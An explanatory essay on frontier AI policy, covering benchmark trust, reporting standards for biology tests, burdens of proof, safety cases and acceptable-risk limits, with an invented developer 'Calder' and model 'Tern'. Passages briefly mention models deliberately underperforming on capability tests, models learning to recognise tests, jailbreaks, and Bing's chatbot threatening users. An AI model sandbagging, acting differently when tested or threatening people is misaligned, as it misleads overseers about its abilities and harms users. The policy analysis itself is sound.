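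There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. The score of 25% may have been honest. But with a private test, the public has to trust whoever can see the questions, and people who thought they were trusting only Epoch were also trusting OpenAI. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the wider risks of evaluators hiding part of their method. Epoch could have reduced the risk in this case by naming its funder, and everyone with access to the problems, when it published its first results.

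### What a report on a biology test should contain

Outsiders who can't run a developer's test may still be able to judge it if the developer describes it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. They fall into six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its design and scoring, the elicitation of the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation of the results.

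Suppose Calder reports that Tern scored below the experts on a virology test. A reader would need to know how Calder chose the experts, how long they had, how many attempts Tern got and whether its safeguards were switched off. The reader would also want to know what score would have changed Calder's conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test questions and elicitation conditions. The companies published the reports before STREAM existed, so they hadn't ignored an agreed standard. Some test questions are also too dangerous to print.

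The EU Code of Practice requires companies to publish summaries of their model reports, but the summaries need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A summary could meet that requirement without the details listed in STREAM. Even a report that met all 28 STREAM criteria might describe a poor test, though readers would be much more likely to notice.

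### Claims that outsiders can refute

Outside researchers are best able to refute broad claims. If Calder says that Tern never helps with weapons, one jailbreak that others can repeat proves it wrong. A researcher can also refute the claim that Tern can't write a working cyberattack by getting Tern to write one. Outsiders can also show that a company changed a promise without announcing it, or advertised the score of a model nobody can download.

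Researchers can also confirm some narrow claims. If Calder says it has blocked a particular jailbreak, the person who found it can try it again. But a claim that Tern is safe also covers attacks nobody has tried and versions that only Calder's staff can use. Calder could also change the public product the day after an outsider tests it.

A lack of published reports of serious flaws is not reassuring. Researchers may have looked hard and found nothing, but they may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, lost their accounts or run out of money. If a developer wants people to treat the lack of bad news as evidence of safety, it has to let researchers look for flaws and publish what they find.

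## How much evidence is enough, and who should have to supply it?

The evidence about a frontier model is usually incomplete even after developers, auditors and outside researchers have examined it, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm first.

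Waiting makes more sense when good evidence is on its way. Good evidence may not be on its way for AI, because models improve from month to month while major laws take years, and tests become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Experts also read the same evidence differently. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some thought dangers such as AI-enabled terrorism were decades away, while others expected severe threats to public safety within a few years.

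How much evidence is enough also depends on the action it has to justify. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. The safeguards were a fairly small burden, and the companies could remove them if the worry proved groundless. A permanent ban on the same models would have needed much stronger evidence.

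### Can a demand for evidence keep evidence from appearing?

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Few people would disagree, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce the evidence.

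Part of their case is that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine safe flights exclude only failure rates above about 28%. All 24 earlier shuttle flights together excluded only rates above about 12%.

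Casper and his co-authors also point to industries that used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history shows that an industry can abuse a reasonable demand for evidence, but people can also make that demand in good faith. The evidence against tobacco was already strong in 1965, whereas the evidence about AI catastrophes is still thin. In both cases, though, companies have held much of the relevant information.

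Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules give the government information it needs.

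They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place. The United States and the United Kingdom each had one, a government institute that studies AI. State laws in California and New York have since added others.

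A legal duty to keep records matters because companies have a reason not to keep them. If an engineer at Calder, the invented developer, writes an email about a flaw in Tern, a lawyer may later read it in court. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about such documents. Without a duty to record risks, some of the evidence policymakers are waiting for may never exist.

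The paper is weakest on costs. It calls the downside of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is fair, but a full outside risk assessment costs far more than a registration form. The paper argues that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but that is less reassuring for a smaller company that has made no such promises.

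### How far apart are the two sides?

One of the paper's targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors, who wanted governments to meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's milestones were too vague to act on, and that five of its authors had business interests in AI that the article didn't disclose. A legislator would have wanted to know about those interests, though they don't refute the argument.

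In 2025 many of the same researchers published a more specific plan, and this time they disclosed such interests. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers. They also observed that fields differ in what they accept as evidence, since health policy relies heavily on randomised trials while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Most of their plan would fit on Casper's list, so the two groups now disagree more about how urgent the rest is than about what to do first.

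Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are more sceptical of precaution. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are speculation expressed as numbers. They concede that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence appears, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, spend much on preparing for alien invasions.

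Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people when the harm hasn't happened, especially if it has a less restrictive alternative. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences, for instance by fixing insecure software. The main objection the essay considers, which the education researcher Stephen Downes quotes, is that resilience requires many more people to act and invest. A government can restrict a handful of developers much more easily than it can get every hospital to update its computers.

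In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology rather than something humanlike. They predict, as a middle-of-the-range view, that AI will be a normal technology, but say they can't be certain. Their preferred policies depend much less on that prediction. For example, secure software is useful whether or not AI is dangerous. Like Casper, they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

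The deeper disagreement is about how quickly advanced AI will spread through society. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that it will spread slowly. Slow spread would let governments gather evidence and build defences as they go, but if AI spreads quickly, rules that only produce evidence might not produce it until after the harm.

### A $50 million safeguard

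Even if everyone agreed on the evidence, Calder could still make a decision that isn't best for society, as a simple calculation shows.

Calder can buy a safeguard for $50 million. It would halve the chance, p, of an accident that would cost society $10 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its price:

0.5 × p × $10 billion > $50 million, so p > 1%

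But Calder would bear only $500 million of the loss, and strangers would bear the rest. If Calder counts only its own money, the calculation becomes

0.5 × p × $500 million > $50 million, so p > 20%

| Chance of the accident without the safeguard | Average loss prevented for society | Average loss prevented for Calder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $1.25 million |
| 5% | $250 million | $12.5 million |
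| 25% | $1.25 billion | $62.5 million |

If the estimate is between 1% and 20%, society would gain from the safeguard but Calder would lose money on it. At 5%, Calder could accept every figure in the regulator's report, reason correctly and still decline to buy. More evidence would change its decision only if it pushed the estimate above 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of gap as a market failure, because many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither make the product nor profit from it.

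The same gap affects how much evidence Calder will pay for. Suppose experts think the chance of the accident is either 0.1% or 10%, and that both are equally likely. On those odds, society should buy the safeguard. A test that revealed the true figure would be worth up to $22.5 million to society, because half the time it would save spending $50 million to prevent an average loss of only $5 million:

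0.5 × ($50 million − $5 million) = $22.5 million

The test is worth nothing to Calder, because Calder wouldn't buy the safeguard whatever the result. Even at 10%, the safeguard would save it only $25 million on average. A company in this position has no financial reason to run the test, which supports Casper's argument that the law should require some evidence.

The example proves only that a developer will sometimes apply the wrong standard if it counts just its own losses. Real developers have more to lose than Calder does here. If an accident also cost Calder $2 billion in lost customers, its total loss would be $2.5 billion, and it would buy the safeguard whenever the chance of an accident was above 4%. Some managers also care about strangers, and developers have held back models at considerable expense.

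Liability could close the gap completely. If a court would make Calder pay the full $10 billion, and Calder could pay it, its threshold would fall to 1%. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for it.

The calculation also leaves out what people lose while they wait for a useful model. Suppose the safeguard delays Tern by a month, in which its users would have gained $150 million. The safeguard then costs $200 million in total, and is worth it to society only if the chance of the accident is above 4%. A regulator who ignores the delay makes Calder's mistake in reverse, since both count only some of the consequences.

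The hardest number to supply is p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but AI catastrophes have no such record. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical decisions and struggles with harms nobody can price. They mention an alternative from climate planning, testing each option against many plausible futures. Calder's safeguard does well on that approach, because it wastes at most $50 million if the danger is imaginary and pays for itself in every future where the chance is above 1%. But the same reasoning could justify a safeguard against almost any danger someone can imagine, and a government can't pay for all those safeguards.

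### Three burdens of proof

If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. There are three main possibilities:

| Who has to show what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | The mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Critics must show that a model is dangerous | The developer releases it | Releasing a dangerous model |
| The developer must show that its model is safe | The developer holds it back | Withholding a useful model |
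| The developer must show more as its models become more capable | It depends on the model's level | Putting the model at the wrong level |

The laboratory trial of novices neither demonstrated uplift nor ruled it out. The first rule, which blocks a model only if uplift is demonstrated, would therefore have cleared the models tested, while the second, which requires uplift to be ruled out, would have blocked them.

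The first rule protects developers from vague fears, and most software reaches the public under it. But the rule works badly when the developer has most of the evidence. A critic of Calder would have to prove that Tern is dangerous without seeing Calder's training records, its internal tests or any version that only staff can use.

The second rule resembles drug approval. In the United States, a company must show the regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) takes this view of AI and says that developers must establish safety for as long as a system operates. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had shown that it was safe, but acknowledges that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". For now, a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban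 on the largest models.

Medicines are easier to judge than Tern because a company tests a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and doctors can count who recovers. Tern has no single purpose, so Calder would have to show that it was safe when used by a programmer, a lonely teenager and a would-be terrorist. A good result with one would be little evidence of safety with the others.

Under the third rule, a weak model needs little evidence and a powerful one needs a great deal. Developers' safety frameworks already work roughly like this. *Taking control* objects that frameworks built on tests for dangerous abilities reverse the burden of proof, because they let a company keep scaling up until a test finds danger. That was a fair criticism in 2023. Anthropic later required a reasoned case that a model was far enough below a threshold, which answers part of the criticism, though Anthropic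 judged that case itself.

A burden of proof that rises with capability also requires someone to measure capability honestly, and a model that deliberately underperforms could lead to too light a burden. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous if more criminals try to use it, or if the systems they attack are poorly defended.

Governments can use the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability, but developers can now make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power when it answers. Casper and colleagues defend such crude thresholds for process rules, because a mistake there leads to some unnecessary paperwork. A mistake about whether to block a release has far more serious consequences, so governments need a better measure for that decision.

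The best argument for the third rule is that people can agree to it before they agree about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 2050 can both accept that a model which passes a certain test needs a certain safeguard. Bommasani and his colleagues favour advance agreement for this reason. Such an agreement is much less useful if the developer can rewrite the test when its models come close to passing, as developers can with their own frameworks.

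### Who writes the safety case?

Safety cases would put the burden of proof on developers, in a form that others can check. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six industries in the UK use them. Calder would first have to explain why releasing Tern is safe, whereas without a safety case anyone who doubts the decision has to find a flaw in the model. A gap in the explanation would count against Calder even if nobody had found a flaw.

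How far the burden shifts depends on who judges the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies promise not to deploy future models until a safety case has passed internal review, and that they share the case with governments. The developer would still judge its own case, though others could read it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have a regulator set the limits on risk and require the developer to present evidence that its activities kept risks below them. OpenAI's September proposal shows that a developer may welcome safety cases, but it would probably be much less comfortable with the second arrangement.

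A more basic objection is that the developer selects the evidence in either arrangement. Suppose Calder runs 40 tests of Tern, and 34 of them are reassuring. Calder's safety case could discuss 20 of the reassuring ones in detail, and every sentence would be true. The staff who wrote it may sincerely believe that the six tests that weren't reassuring were badly designed, and people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for reasons to think so.

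A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Engineers already had decades of experience with that type of aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, as they often are with frontier AI, and that relying on them could create a false sense of safety.

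A reviewer can make it harder for a developer to select only favourable evidence. The reviewer could require Calder to register its tests before running them and list every result, as medical researchers do with trials. The reviewer could also choose some of the tests, or pay a second team to write the strongest case against release. Casper and colleagues propose that authorities receive developers' unredacted documents, and that courts compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals. If every other company had reported a test for sandbagging and Calder hadn't, a judge could ask why. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined in 2025 had given courts that power.

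### Is acceptable risk a technical question?

Even a perfect safety case can only show that a risk is below some limit, and someone has to choose that limit. In older industries, a public body usually sets it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often American aircraft may suffer a catastrophic failure. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators typically have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The American nuclear regulator's goal is that a reactor should raise cancer rates among people living nearby by no more than 0.1%.

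Engineers helped set these limits, but they couldn't have derived them from physics. The limits reflect a view of what electricity is worth and how much danger a plant's neighbours should have to accept for other people's benefit.

For frontier AI, developers mostly choose the limit themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Developers also choose what to compare the risk with. Ziosi and colleagues describe how companies increasingly consider only the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, which might be their own last model or a competitor's. If each new model may be 5% riskier than the one before, the risk doubles after about 15 releases:

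1.05^15 ≈ 2.08

Nobody would have decided to accept twice the original risk, and each release would have looked reasonable when it happened.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that governments should decide how much risk to tolerate and developers should have to show that they stay within it. This seems right in principle, since the people who might be harmed can vote out a government but have no say over Calder's managers. But if a legislature limited the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million per year, nobody could tell whether Tern met the limit. A public body therefore needs technical advice about which limits anyone can check, even if the choice among them is political.

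Politicians also depend on others for their information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to US agencies, cites earlier warnings of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying regulators with large amounts of complicated material. An official who chooses a limit from the options in Calder's 400-page submission has the authority to decide, but Calder may already have made most of the decision by choosing those options. Panels that include members of the public, an idea that Ziosi and colleagues mention, could bring in people with less commercial stake, though the panels would still need advisers who don't work for developers.

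Some comparisons have no technical answer. A model might slightly raise the chance of an epidemic, make fraud easier and help doctors diagnose cancer earlier. Specialists can estimate each effect separately, with varying success, but they can't determine from their expertise how many earlier diagnoses would justify a given increase in the chance of an epidemic. A developer that releases the model decides this for everyone, whether or not its managers thought about it in those terms.
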